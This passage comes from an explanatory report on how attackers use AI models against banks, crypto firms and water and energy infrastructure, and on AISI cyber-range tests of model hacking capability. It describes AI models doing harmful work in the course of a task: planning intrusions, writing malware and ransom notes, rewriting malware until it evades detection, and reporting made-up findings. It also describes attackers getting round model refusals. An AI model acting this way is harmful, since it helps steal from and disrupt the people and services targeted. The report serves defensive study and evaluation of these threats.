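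In the largest theft, hackers took about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in February 2025. The FBI also attributed this theft to North Korea. The hackers broke into the computer of a developer at the company that supplied Bybit's wallet software, then changed what Bybit's staff saw on their screens so that the staff approved what looked like a routine transfer. Like the later Indian cases, the theft relied on a normal approval process. The main published investigations did not attribute any part of it to AI.

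Most public evidence of North Korean AI use concerns deception. In June 2025 the security firm Huntress described an attack on an employee of a cryptocurrency foundation. The employee joined a video call with AI-generated fakes of senior colleagues. When the employee's microphone did not work, the fake colleagues suggested installing an extension, which was malware. Huntress attributed the attack to a North Korean group known for targeting cryptocurrency firms.

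Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, described a similar case in February 2026, in which the victim reported seeing a fake video of another cryptocurrency company's chief executive. Mandiant attributed the intrusion to a North Korean group but could not recover evidence to confirm that AI had produced the video. This type of fake is hard to verify afterwards because it may leave no trace on the victim's computer, and investigators then have only the victim's memory of the call. Neither company said how much was stolen.

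North Korea also earns money from workers who get remote jobs at foreign companies under false identities and send their wages home. Some have also used their access to steal data. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that such workers were using Claude to invent professional backgrounds, pass coding tests and do the work once hired. Some seemed unable to program or to communicate professionally in English without it. This is fairly direct evidence that AI added capability, although the capability was for getting and keeping a job, and the employers Anthropic described were mainly technology companies.

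In the fake video calls, AI improved a method that North Korean hackers already used. The Carnegie timeline for April 2022 includes a Lazarus campaign that used targeted messages to spread malware hidden in cryptocurrency apps. Lazarus had to make those messages convincing without a modern chatbot. A realistic video of a colleague may fool people who would ignore such a message, but nobody has published a comparison of their success rates.

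The totals stolen are a poor guide to what AI contributes. The blockchain analysis firm Chainalysis estimated that North Korea stole about $2 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, a record, but roughly three quarters of that came from the exchange Bybit alone.

### Strength of the evidence

The table grades the evidence of AI use separately from the evidence of harm to financial firms. "Strong" means that investigators had the attackers' own records or that more than one party confirmed the claim. "Moderate" means that one organisation with direct access to the evidence made the claim, but outsiders cannot check it. "Weak" means that the claim is based on inference, unverified files or a victim's recollection.

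| Case | Evidence of AI use | Evidence of harm to financial firms |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign, 2025 | Moderate: Anthropic's own records, which it has not released | None: Anthropic reported no breach at a bank |
| South Korea, 2026 | Strong for the attacker whose files CrowdStrike found; weak for most other break-ins | Strong: banks and regulators confirmed the data leaks; regulators also reported thefts from smaller firms, without linking them to the same attacker |
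| CyberCartel, 2026 | Strong: the group's own files, and Anthropic's decision to block it | Weak: a database of stolen credentials, with no confirmed number of breaches or losses |
| India, Crafty Falcon, 2026 | Moderate: official findings without published evidence | Moderate: official reports of unauthorised transfers, without victims or exact sums |
| India, altered payment records, 2026 | Weak: CERT-In reported the AI tools separately | Moderate: official reports of unauthorised payments, without sums |
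| North Korean fake video calls, 2025–26 | Weak: mainly what victims remembered seeing | Moderate: investigators found malware but gave no losses |
| Ronin and Bybit thefts, 2022 and 2025 | None published | Strong: about $2.1 billion stolen in total |

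## What is known about AI in attacks on water, power and other infrastructure?

As of early December 2026, no government, company or investigator had publicly linked physical damage at an infrastructure site to an attacker's use of AI. Attackers had used AI models against infrastructure operators. Attackers had also stopped water pumps and a power plant's turbine, but no public evidence showed that AI played a part in stopping them. The table uses the same grades of evidence as the one for financial firms.

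| Case | Evidence of AI use | Did the attacker reach operational technology? | Reported physical effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens industrial controllers in the US, 2026 | Moderate | Yes, according to US agencies | None |
| US water systems, summer 2026 | None published | Yes | Lost pressure, flooding, stopped pumps |
| Water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, January 2026 | Strong | No sign that it did | None |
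| Health and emergency services, 2025 | Moderate | No sign that it did | None |
| Polish energy sites and a manufacturer, December 2025 | Weak, and only at the manufacturer | Yes, at wind and solar farms and a heating plant | A turbine stopped for a short time |

### The warning about Siemens controllers

The most direct official claim of AI use against industrial equipment is in *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), an advisory (AA26-231A) issued on 19 August by the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI, the Department of Energy and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The agencies wrote that unidentified attackers were searching the internet for poorly protected Siemens controllers and using AI-generated scripts to exploit them. Most of the targets were in manufacturing, energy, water,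 chemicals, food and agriculture, and commercial buildings.

The advisory's phrase "AI-assisted development" refers to writing attack software. The attackers started from an open-source library for communicating with Siemens controllers, which already lets a program read and change a controller's memory. They used AI to write scripts that used this library, revise them quickly, and produce tools that resembled ordinary monitoring software. The agencies did not describe an AI agent carrying out attacks by itself, so this was assisted activity on the scale introduced earlier.

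The agencies said that AI was "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required" to produce working scripts. They did not explain how they knew that AI had generated the scripts, or compare them with scripts people had written without AI. Several agencies referred questions to the White House and the NSA, which had not replied when Greig (2026) reported the warning in *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks*. The agencies may have evidence they cannot release, but outsiders have to take the claim on trust.

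The agencies described mostly preparation, with some intrusion. Attackers got into controllers that had default passwords or minimal protection, and used their access to study the sites. They also wrote data to controllers, which the agencies thought might have been a test or groundwork for a later attack. It is unclear how much of this data was written to victims' equipment and how much to devices the attackers used for practice. The agencies named no victims, gave no number of affected controllers and reported no damage.

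Brian Proctor, who runs the industrial security-testing company Frenos, told Greig that this was "the first half of an effects operation", meaning an attack intended to disrupt a physical process. He thought the second half would take little effort. That is plausible if the attacker only wants to disable a controller, but making a plant run dangerously takes more knowledge of the site.

### The attacks on US water systems

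About three weeks before the Siemens warning, attackers disrupted controllers at water utilities in several states. On a Monday in late July, the water operator in Braham, Minnesota, found that the treatment plant's pump had stopped. NPR's *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* reports that the town asked its residents, who number about 1,700, to save water and drew on a storage tank. Workers took manual control of the pump and restored the flow in a couple of hours.

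Braham was one of more than 30 Minnesota communities that attackers hit at about the same time. By early August, at least 12 states had reported attacks, according to CBS News' *At least 12 states report cyberattacks on water systems*. CISA later counted more than 100 internet-exposed water and wastewater systems that attackers had targeted during July. SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026) calls these systems utilities in its headline, but one utility can own several systems. The attacks may not have harmed every targeted system.

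The FBI and EPA described the method on 30 July in *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026). The attackers connected over the internet to two models of Rockwell Automation controller, then changed the controllers' network addresses and set new passwords. Staff could no longer monitor the connected equipment, and in some cases it stopped working. At least one organisation also found changes to the programs in its controllers.

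Utilities reported flooding and a loss of water pressure, which can let untreated groundwater seep into the pipes. In an alert the same day, CISA (2026) said the attacks had led to long periods of manual operation and to notices telling residents to boil their water. Most affected utilities kept running. Minnesota's IT agency told Fortune (2026) that it called a community "impacted" if investigators had confirmed malicious activity in its water technology, whether or not anyone's supply had failed.

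US intelligence agencies assessed that Iran was probably responsible for the Minnesota attacks, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. spy agencies suspect Iran launched cyberattack on Minnesota water facilities* (2026), partly because Iranian-linked hackers had already been attacking the same kind of equipment. In April, seven US government bodies published *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), which they updated on 22 July, days before the Minnesota attacks. They said that an Iranian-affiliated group had been disrupting American controllers since at least March, and that such attacks had escalated, probably in response to the hostilities between Iran and the United States and Israel. In an earlier campaign that began in November 2023, CyberAv3ngers, a group that the US government says belongs to Iran's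 Revolutionary Guard, compromised at least 75 controllers.

The security firm Tenable found the pattern of the July attack consistent with the Iranian group CyberAv3ngers but did not attribute it, according to the Washington Examiner's *Officials say Iran was likely behind cyberattack targeting Minnesota water systems* (2026). This match is fairly weak evidence, because the US government had already published a description of the group's methods and others could copy them. Officials quoted in SEJ's *US Sees Iran Likely Behind Cyberattack on 30+ Minnesota Water Systems* (2026) said their assessment that Iran was likely responsible was preliminary. They warned that the hackers might be posing as Iranians, though former intelligence officials thought this unlikely. President Trump doubted that Iran was responsible and blamed Minnesota's own officials, according to Schneier's *Iran Cyberattacks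 Against Minnesota Water Systems* (2026).

No published evidence ties AI to the water attacks. Neither the FBI and EPA notice nor the CISA alert mentions AI, and the method required little skill. The FBI and EPA wrote that the attackers had turned on password protection, which suggests that some controllers had no password before the attacks. An attacker could have asked a model for a script to repeat the steps at many sites, but a programmer could write one without AI.

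News reports have sometimes conflated the water attacks with the Siemens warning. Sabin (2026), in *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack*, writes that hackers used an AI-generated script against a device that had "played a key role" in the water attacks. That is true only of programmable logic controllers in general, because the script was for Siemens models and the FBI had seen the July behaviour only on Rockwell ones.

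A Siemens series appears in both the July update on Iranian activity and the August advisory, and the five agencies described the Siemens activity as part of a wider threat to controllers. But they did not blame Iran for it or say that the same people had attacked the water utilities. The methods also differ, since the Iranian-affiliated group connected to its victims with the manufacturers' own programming software.

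Sabin also cites a Telegraph report that Iranian-backed hackers caused a four-day shutdown at a British power plant at about the time the water attacks began. The wider electricity supply was unaffected. In late August, the type of plant and the devices the hackers had reached were still unknown. Markus Mueller of the industrial security firm Nozomi Networks had medium confidence that the same attacker was behind the British and American incidents. Although Sabin's article is about AI, it gives no evidence that the hackers used AI at the plant.

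### Intrusions that stayed in office networks

There is much better evidence that AI was used in an attack on a water utility serving the Monterrey area of Mexico. An unknown attacker broke into the utility's office network in January 2026, during a campaign against several Mexican government organisations. Gambit Security recovered a large collection of the attacker's materials and asked Dragos, which specialises in industrial security, to help analyse the utility case. Dragos' report, *AI in the Breach*, is based on more than 350 of these items, mostly malicious scripts written by AI.

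The attacker used Anthropic's Claude to plan the intrusion and to write and run the tools, and OpenAI's GPT models to analyse the stolen data and write it up in Spanish. Claude's main program was 17,000 lines long, and Claude kept revising it as parts failed. A separate system for controlling compromised machines went from a basic version to a fully working one in two days. The techniques were already public. Dragos thought the main change was speed, since work that would have taken days or weeks took hours.

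The attacker had shown no earlier interest in industrial equipment. While mapping the office network, Claude found a server that passed data between the utility's office and industrial systems, and identified it as a valuable target without being told what it was. Claude read the manufacturer's documentation, drew up lists of likely passwords and tried them automatically. None worked, and Dragos found no evidence that the attacker had reached the industrial systems.

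Dragos nevertheless calls the route that Claude developed "viable", which seems too strong because the route failed. However, the login page needed only a password, and behind it was a platform for monitoring and controlling industrial equipment. Dragos does not say what someone could have done to the pumps after getting in. The company sells monitoring for industrial networks and recommends such monitoring in its article, so it could benefit from alarming readers. But it also says that current models provide no new abilities specific to industrial systems, and that it had not seen AI autonomously disrupting infrastructure in real attacks.

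An earlier campaign used Claude Code against at least 17 organisations, including health providers, emergency services and government bodies. Anthropic (2025) reported in August that the attacker had used Claude Code to search for targets, collect passwords and enter networks. Claude also chose which data to steal, worked out from victims' financial records how much to demand, and wrote the ransom notes. The Japan Times (2025) reported demands of $75,000 to $500,000 in cryptocurrency, while Anthropic said some exceeded $500,000.

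The attacker threatened to publish the stolen data but did not encrypt it with ransomware, which can prevent hospital staff from accessing patient records while treating people. Anthropic did not report any interruption to medical care or emergency calls, or any access to equipment that controls a physical process. It also mentioned an attempt to compromise telecommunications infrastructure in Vietnam but did not report any effect on service.

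### Poland's energy attacks

The Polish attacks of December 2025 come closest to combining suspected AI use with a physical effect, though the two occurred at different sites. On 29 December attackers struck at least 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company and a plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers. CERT Polska, one of Poland's national cyber-response teams, concludes in its *Energy Sector Incident Report* that a single attacker was responsible and wanted only to destroy.

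The suspected use of AI was at the manufacturer, where the attacker spread a wiper (malware that destroys files) through the company's network. The Hacker News (2026) reports a suspicion that a language model wrote the core of this wiper. The attacker used a different wiper at the large heating plant, where security software blocked it.

In August 2026, CERT Polska disclosed another attack in its *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*. The attack shut down a steam turbine and the process water treatment system at a smaller plant that generates electricity and supplies heat to 50,000 residents. Operators responded quickly and homes kept their heat. CERT Polska's published summary of this attack does not mention AI.

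### From a network to a physical process

To move a valve, an intruder who can read a utility's email must still find a way from the office network to the industrial one, which the attacker in Monterrey tried and failed to do. The intruder must then understand the equipment, defeat the protections around it, and stop the staff from taking over by hand.

Industrial equipment is hard to learn because it is old and varied. Controllers from different manufacturers use specialised protocols that most office computers never need, and some devices communicate over simple serial cables. Polish grid companies usually require a serial link between a wind farm and their own control system, which makes it harder for an attacker who has taken over the farm to get into the grid company's network. But old equipment can also help attackers, because its known weaknesses often go unfixed.

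Mueller told Sabin that attackers might once have had to buy a device or study its manuals before they could attack it. AI can shorten this step, as it did in Monterrey when Claude read the gateway's documentation. But each site uses a product in its own way, which the manual doesn't describe.

An attacker who finds the number 18 in a controller's memory can't tell from the number alone what it does. It could be the level in a tank at one waterworks, the number of minutes before a pump starts at another, and an unused setting at a third. Changing it to 50 might overflow the tank, delay the pump or do nothing. To know which, the attacker needs the site's own program or drawings, or has to watch the readings long enough to work it out. The agencies thought the attackers studying Siemens controllers were reading data for this sort of purpose.

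The attack on Polish wind and solar farms shows that the disruption depends on what the compromised devices do. The attacker used default passwords to reach the units that let grid companies monitor and control the farms remotely, then corrupted or deleted the software on them. The grid companies lost contact with the farms, but the farms kept generating electricity because they did not need these units to do so. CERT Polska said the attacker's access could have allowed them to interrupt generation. Even the loss of all 30 farms would not have destabilised the national grid.

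Safety systems are another obstacle for attackers. Engineers expect equipment to fail, so they program controllers to sound alarms and stop machines when a reading goes outside safe limits. Many plants also have mechanical protections, such as relief valves that open when the pressure gets too high, and nobody can switch off a purely mechanical valve over a network.

The Iranian-affiliated group that US agencies described in July got past some of the programmed protections. It copied the programs from controllers, altered them and put them back. At one American site, the altered program kept the equipment working but overrode the instructions that held it within safe limits. The agencies also found that the group's changes had disabled shutdown and alarm functions, so equipment could become unsafe without operators knowing. They reported disruption and financial losses, but no explosion or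 destroyed machinery. This is the most advanced manipulation of a physical process in any of these cases, and the agencies did not mention AI when describing how the group did it.

Staff can often limit the damage by running equipment by hand, as they did in Braham. The FBI and EPA found that the effect of the July attacks depended partly on whether a utility could run equipment by hand, and partly on whether the controller controlled equipment or only monitored it. Manual operation works only if the utility has enough trained people and they notice the problem, which is why disabled alarms are dangerous.

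### Controllers on the open internet

Many of the controllers hit in the July attacks were attached to cellular modems with no firewall or gateway in between, according to Paganini (2026), in *CISA Warns Water Utilities*, so the intruders did not need to go through an office network. Utilities use these modems to reach pumps and tanks at remote sites. CISA warned that contractors or equipment suppliers had installed some of them without the utility recording it, so even a well-run utility might not know that its controllers were exposed.

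Attackers can find such controllers through commercial services that continually scan the internet and list the devices they find. If a controller has a default password or none, attackers can then connect to it much as an engineer would. The FBI and EPA pointed out that a contractor may set up many customers' networks in the same way, so a method that works at one utility may work at others.

A controller can be attacked even when it is kept off the public internet. At the smaller Polish heating plant, the attacker got in through a private mobile network, which a phone company sets up for one customer's devices. A configuration mistake allowed any device on that network to connect to any other. CERT Polska believes this was the first real attack of its kind and says the same configuration is common in Poland and probably elsewhere. Nine days before CERT Polska published this finding, the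 FBI and EPA had listed private mobile networks among the ways to protect remote equipment.

Crude attacks are particularly easy when a controller is exposed. An attacker who only wants to cause trouble can lock the owner out without knowing what the controller does, and this may stop a town's pump. A more ambitious attacker needs to know more, but may learn some of it from the exposed controller, which stores the program that runs the site. The Iranian-affiliated group copied such programs before changing them.

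## At which stages of an attack do language models help?

Attackers have used language models at every stage of an intrusion, but mostly before they break in. They routinely use the models to research targets, write deceptive messages and produce malicious software. They have used them less often to move through a victim's network, though this is becoming more common. Only a few published cases show criminals using a model to make money from what they stole.

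### What the developers can see

Most of the evidence comes from threat reports by four companies that make or sell AI models: Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. A developer can examine how people use its own models, so it may see an attacker preparing before any victim notices. It can't see someone running an open-weight model on a private machine, and it may never learn whether anyone used the malware its model helped to write. Google also has evidence from Mandiant, whose staff investigate victims' networks whichever model the attacker used. They can see the damage but often have to infer the use of AI.

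The companies also choose which cases to publish. The case studies in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) are mostly about scams and covert influence campaigns, so the company's more useful reports on hacking are from October 2025. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, covers the most notable cases the company found over eight months and warns that they are not typical.

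*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) has the best figures on how common each use is. It uses the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue to classify the activity of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026.

| What the account used Claude for | Share of the 832 accounts |
|---|---|
| Avoiding detection, by any method | 84% |
| Writing malware | 67% |
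| Disguising files or code | 65% |
| Collecting data from a compromised computer | 56% |
| Weakening a victim's defences | 55% |
| Moving from one machine to others in a network | 6.5% |

These figures probably understate how often attackers use models for ordinary research. According to the May edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), attackers most often use models as everyone else does, to look things up and solve technical problems. Asking who runs a company's finance department is less likely to get an account banned than asking for a password stealer. Anthropic also included only accounts whose activity it could describe in detail, which favours people who did a lot of obviously malicious work.

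### Before the break-in

Google saw attackers ask models for the staff hierarchies of large companies, especially in finance, security and human resources, and for details of the companies' suppliers. One attacker tried to identify the exact make and model of a target's computer and asked for photographs of the person using it. Attackers could already find much of this information by hand, but a model can read the sources for them and cover many targets.

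Research of this kind helps attackers write more convincing messages. Microsoft's *Threat actor abuse of AI accelerates from tool to cyberattack surface* (2026) lists better lures among the main benefits of AI for attackers. OpenAI (2025) banned a group of accounts that used ChatGPT to support phishing and write scripts. It linked them to hackers who appeared to serve Chinese intelligence and had targeted Taiwan's semiconductor industry. A Russian espionage group described in Anthropic's September report went further and used AI to set up web addresses for phishing, send the emails and watch for victims who fell for them.

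Phishing is probably more common than the developers' figures suggest, because a good phishing email closely resembles an ordinary business email.

The next step is to find a weakness. Google reports that APT45, a North Korean group, sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse publicly known vulnerabilities and check that exploits for them worked. Google thought managing so many exploits would have been impractical without AI. Anthropic describes criminals racing to attack newly fixed flaws before organisations install the fixes.

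Reports of attackers using AI to find previously unknown flaws are much rarer. Google announced its first case in May. Criminals had an exploit that bypassed the second login check (such as a code sent to a phone) in a popular system administration tool. Google had "high confidence" that AI had helped them find the flaw and write the exploit, but it inferred this from the style of the code. The exploit worked only for someone with a valid username and password, and Google may have stopped the criminals before they used it.

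Anthropic's September report describes two more cases. In one, Chinese-speaking operators, two of them undergraduates, used AI to research security products around the clock and confirmed several previously unknown flaws in their own laboratory. One of their systems produced more than a dozen possible flaws in network equipment in a month, though finding suspicious code is easier than proving that someone can exploit it. In the other case, a French-speaking political activist used Claude to develop an exploit for an undocumented flaw in the website software WordPress. The exploit worked on at least four victims' sites.

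The evidence is broadest for the use of language models to write malicious software. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) reports that accounts linked to Russian-speaking criminals were trying to develop and improve password stealers and a program for controlling other people's computers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) describes a criminal with only basic coding skills who sold ransomware that AI had written. Governments have also reported this use, in the American warning about Siemens controllers and in CERT-In's account of attacks on Indian financial firms.

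Attackers also use models to disguise their software. Google studied two programs that Russian-linked hackers had used against Ukrainian organisations and found that a model had probably written large amounts of harmless filler code to hide the malicious parts. One of the programs contained 32 checks of whether the computer was set to daylight saving time.

A few malicious programs query a model while running. Ordinary malware follows instructions its author wrote in advance, so it may fail on a device the author did not expect. PromptSpy, a malicious program for Android phones, sends a description of the victim's screen to one of Google's models, which returns instructions on where to tap or swipe. Google found no apps containing PromptSpy in its official app store. Malware of this type stops adapting if it loses access to the model, and Google said it had disabled the resources linked to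 PromptSpy.

### Inside the victim's network

Once inside a network, an intruder has to learn how it is laid out, find more passwords and reach the machines that hold valuable data. Only 54 of the 832 accounts used Claude to move between machines, and many standard techniques for attacking company networks and cloud services were also uncommon.

Anthropic's short summary of the study nevertheless emphasises attackers' use of AI in the later, more complex stages of an attack. The study's figures suggest a modest shift in that direction. Between the first and second halves of the year, searches for user accounts inside a victim's network rose by 8.9 percent and automated copying of data by 6.2 percent, while development of malware and other attack tools fell by 12 percent. But Guru and colleagues also write that the concentration of AI use in the early stages remained stable throughout.

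Anthropic scored each account for risk using its own measure, which combines the attacker's profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential harm. The share rated medium or higher grew from about 33 percent to 56 percent, though Anthropic acknowledges that better detection may explain part of the increase. Because the score combines these factors, it does not measure how many attacks succeeded.

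The September case studies contain far more activity inside networks. Several involved suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and demands payment not to publish it. In one break-in, they went from a single stolen developer credential to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Anthropic says the person in charge often did not understand the systems under attack and left the details to the AI. The cases are good evidence that attackers can use models this way, but Anthropic selected them because they were unusual, so they can't reliably show how many attackers do.

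### Stolen data and money

Thieves often take more data than they can read, and some of it may be in a language they don't know. Microsoft lists sorting stolen data among the main uses of AI. The Russian espionage group used Claude to extract and organise hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. The French-speaking activist combined data from earlier leaks with data he or she had stolen, and built a search engine for the tens of millions of records so that people could look up members of a political movement by name. Anthropic says one person made the whole platform.

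There is less evidence of models helping criminals to get paid. The clearest example involving ransom demands is the 2025 extortion campaign in which Claude worked out how much each victim could afford. The main published example of someone using a model to look for buyers is the South Korean attacker, who asked where to sell bank data. One suspected ShinyHunters affiliate used AI to develop an online shop for stolen payment cards. The suspect, like other criminals in the September report, paid for some of the AI work with a victim's stolen access key, which made the activity appear to come from the victim.

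Criminals may not need much help selling stolen data, since markets for it existed long before chatbots. AI developers may also see little of these sales, which take place on messaging services and criminal forums.

### When an agent links the stages

An attacker who uses a chatbot has to copy its answer, run the code, read the result and ask the next question. If an intrusion takes 50 such steps and the attacker spends ten minutes on each, one victim takes more than eight hours of one person's time, even if the model answers instantly. An agent carries out these steps itself, which removes most of the delay, and the attacker can start several agents on different victims at once.

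In the second quarter of 2026, a criminal with access to an organisation's cloud systems used a group of agents to build and launch a large password-stealing operation in under six hours, according to CyberInsider's summary of Google's findings. Another criminal attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days. Anthropic says the attacker repeated one working method against all of them with small changes. The French-speaking activist listed 42 organisations as targets and got into at least 14.

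The attackers in Anthropic's September report used stolen passwords, phishing and SQL injection, and exploited unpatched equipment. None of the attacks depended on an entirely new technique. Anthropic argues that cheaper labour makes it worthwhile to attack organisations that once offered too little reward. This is plausible, although its case studies can't show which victims the attackers would otherwise have ignored.

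People still make some of the important decisions. Microsoft said in March that people controlled targets, objectives and the deployment of attack tools, according to VPN Central's *Microsoft says hackers now use AI across every stage of the attack chain*. Six months later, Anthropic found that people were still heavily involved in choosing targets, reviewing results and making money. In several of the most serious intrusions, a person directed every step.

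Attackers are starting to automate other decisions, such as whether to exploit a weakness. The operators of the 2025 espionage campaign still approved each attack, but the criminal who targeted AI companies used a system that looked for weaknesses in websites and exploited them without waiting for approval.

On 16 November 2026 Google reported what it considered the first fully automated AI cyberattack, by Russian-speaking hackers using a system called exploit_agent (Otto, 2026, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*). Whether it was the first depends on how "fully automated" is defined. Anthropic had already described agents that spent hours or days stealing data from several victims with minimal supervision, and Straiker had found no sign of manual work in CyberCartel's attacks. In all these cases, though, a person had built or set up the system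 and stood to benefit from it.

### Where models fail attackers

The best-documented failure is that models make things up, as Claude did when it reported false findings during the 2025 espionage campaign. The exploit that Google described in May included a made-up severity rating for the flaw, but this did not stop the exploit from working. A false report of success causes more trouble, because an agent may base its next steps on access it does not have.

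Attackers have responded by adding checks. In Anthropic's September cases, one system retested each reported weakness to see whether it gave access. Another compared findings from different models, and a third instructed its agents to provide evidence. These checks may catch many false findings, but they use extra time and computing power. They also suggest the attackers did not trust the models' first answers.

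Agents can also be easy to detect, because one that quickly tries one approach after another may leave a trail of failed logins and error messages in the victim's records. Otto reports Google's finding that automated attack tools sacrifice stealth for speed and leave conspicuous traces even when they succeed. These traces help defenders only if somebody is watching for them, and the lack of round-the-clock monitoring was one of the common failings at South Korean financial firms. Without it, an attacker who needs three hours on a Saturday night may finish before staff notice anything on Monday.

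Other attackers have used AI to avoid detection. The Russian espionage group had agents check whether security products recognised its malware. If one did, the agents rewrote the malware until it was no longer detected. Defenders normally expect attackers to lose some time when their malware is identified. This system shortened that delay, at least for security tools that look for known files.

Refusals are harder to assess, because an attacker who gives up after a refusal may leave nothing worth a case study. Refusals did not stop CyberCartel, which had its own attack code as a backup. An attacker can also try another developer's model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that people who misuse AI may use different models at different points in their work, though it does not say how often they switch because of a refusal.

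Models can also have difficulty with complicated systems and long operations. Google wrote in May that even leading models had trouble with the complex rules large organisations use to decide who may see or do what. An intruder has to understand those rules to get from an ordinary employee's account to an administrator's. In a long operation, a model starting a new session does not automatically have information from the last one. The Chinese-speaking operators got around this by saving target lists, stolen passwords and standing instructions for later sessions. Google found another attacker, with suspected links to China, using a separate memory system to keep track of possible ways into a target.

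It is unclear which of these failures newer models have reduced. Agents now work for longer without help, but better harnesses may explain as much of that progress as better models do. Anthropic's case studies give no error rates for comparing the 2025 campaign with the 2026 attacks. The attackers in those hacking cases used Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and the company found no malicious hacking with its more capable Fable and Mythos models. The reported failures may therefore be a poor guide to how the most capable models would perform for an attacker.

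## How capable are models at hacking in controlled tests?

In November 2026, two OpenAI models took over a simulated company network that security specialists had designed to resist attack. The models had no human help, but no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave them more access than the testers had intended. There is less evidence on how much models help people hack. The main randomised trial found no statistically significant benefit, but it used models from 2025.

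Unlike investigators of real attacks, researchers running a test can choose the model, record everything it does and repeat the attack.

### How a cyber range works

A cyber range is a simulated computer network for practising or measuring attacks. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs the best-known cyber-range tests of AI models. AISI describes its ranges as networks of simulated machines, services and vulnerabilities that experts arrange into a chain, so that each successful step makes the next one possible. The model starts with access to the network, so it does not have to choose a victim or send a phishing email.

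Testers connect the model to tools through a harness and give it a goal, such as control of an administrator's account. The model then works until it reaches the goal or uses up its budget. Testers usually set the budget in tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, which average about three quarters of an English word. A run counts as a success if the model reaches the goal, and testers may also count the steps completed in unsuccessful runs.

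AISI's cyber range The Last Ones, for example, has 32 steps, from exploring a company's network to taking full control of it. AISI estimated that a person would need 20 hours to complete them, and it gave each model up to 100 million tokens.

Testers also use capture-the-flag challenges, in which the attacker exploits a weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of text, the "flag". These test one skill at a time, so a model can be good at them and still fail on a range, where it has to keep track of many machines and recover from its mistakes.

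### The first successes

No model had finished all 32 steps of The Last Ones before Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, whose results AISI published in April 2026 in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview also solved 73 percent of expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

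AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself once it had access to the network. AISI would not say whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon became the second model to complete the range. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI thought hacking ability was increasingly a by-product of general improvements in programming and working independently. If so, developers may make models better at hacking without trying to. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview later completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. With only ten attempts each, the difference between three and six successes could easily be chance.

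AISI also measures progress by time horizon, the length of task a model can complete with a given reliability, where length is the time a human expert would need. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports AISI's February 2026 estimate that the horizon at 80 percent reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. In November 2025, AISI had estimated a doubling time of 8 months. The horizon would grow about 2.8-fold in a year under the earlier estimate and almost 6-fold under the newer one.

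Those figures depend on how many tokens the models can use. The February estimate used a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, a fortieth of the limit for The Last Ones. AISI later found that raising the limit changes both how capable models appear and how fast they appear to improve.

### The hardened network

AISI's next major result was on a much harder range called Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes separate corporate, management and research sections, with encrypted or signed internal traffic, software that monitors for malicious activity, and a dedicated computer for administrators. AISI built the range with the US security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The testers did not deliberately leave a weak path for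 the model to find, as they had in earlier ranges.

The models started on a machine connected to the network, without a username or password for the company's systems. The testers told them to gain administrative control of the Windows computers in the research section and gave no further guidance.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that both models succeeded in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from July, never succeeded.

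| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that an unrelated technical fault ended a twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra early. AISI noted that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions.

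Some coverage made the result sound faster than it was. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) refers to the quickest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The typical run took almost three times as long. Other reports contrasted those five hours with the five months AISI spent building the range. As Thesis9 points out, this compares making a test with passing it, so it doesn't show how AI compares with human attackers.

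The cost is still remarkably low, but it covers only the use of the model, not the harness or the work of choosing a victim and getting into its network.

The model succeeded in all twelve runs, which is strong evidence that it usually succeeds against this network. If its true success rate were below about 78 percent, it would get a perfect score less than one time in 20. The result is weaker evidence about how it would do against other networks, because every run attacked the same one.

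AISI also noted that the models formed theories about how the protected services behaved, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, which it had not seen on its earlier ranges. This matters because the attackers in Anthropic's September case studies had relied on known techniques, which an organisation can prepare for by fixing known weaknesses. Zero Energy is smaller than most company networks, but it is divided into separate sections, so the models also faced some of the difficulty with access rules that Google had described in May.

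### The conditions of the Zero Energy test

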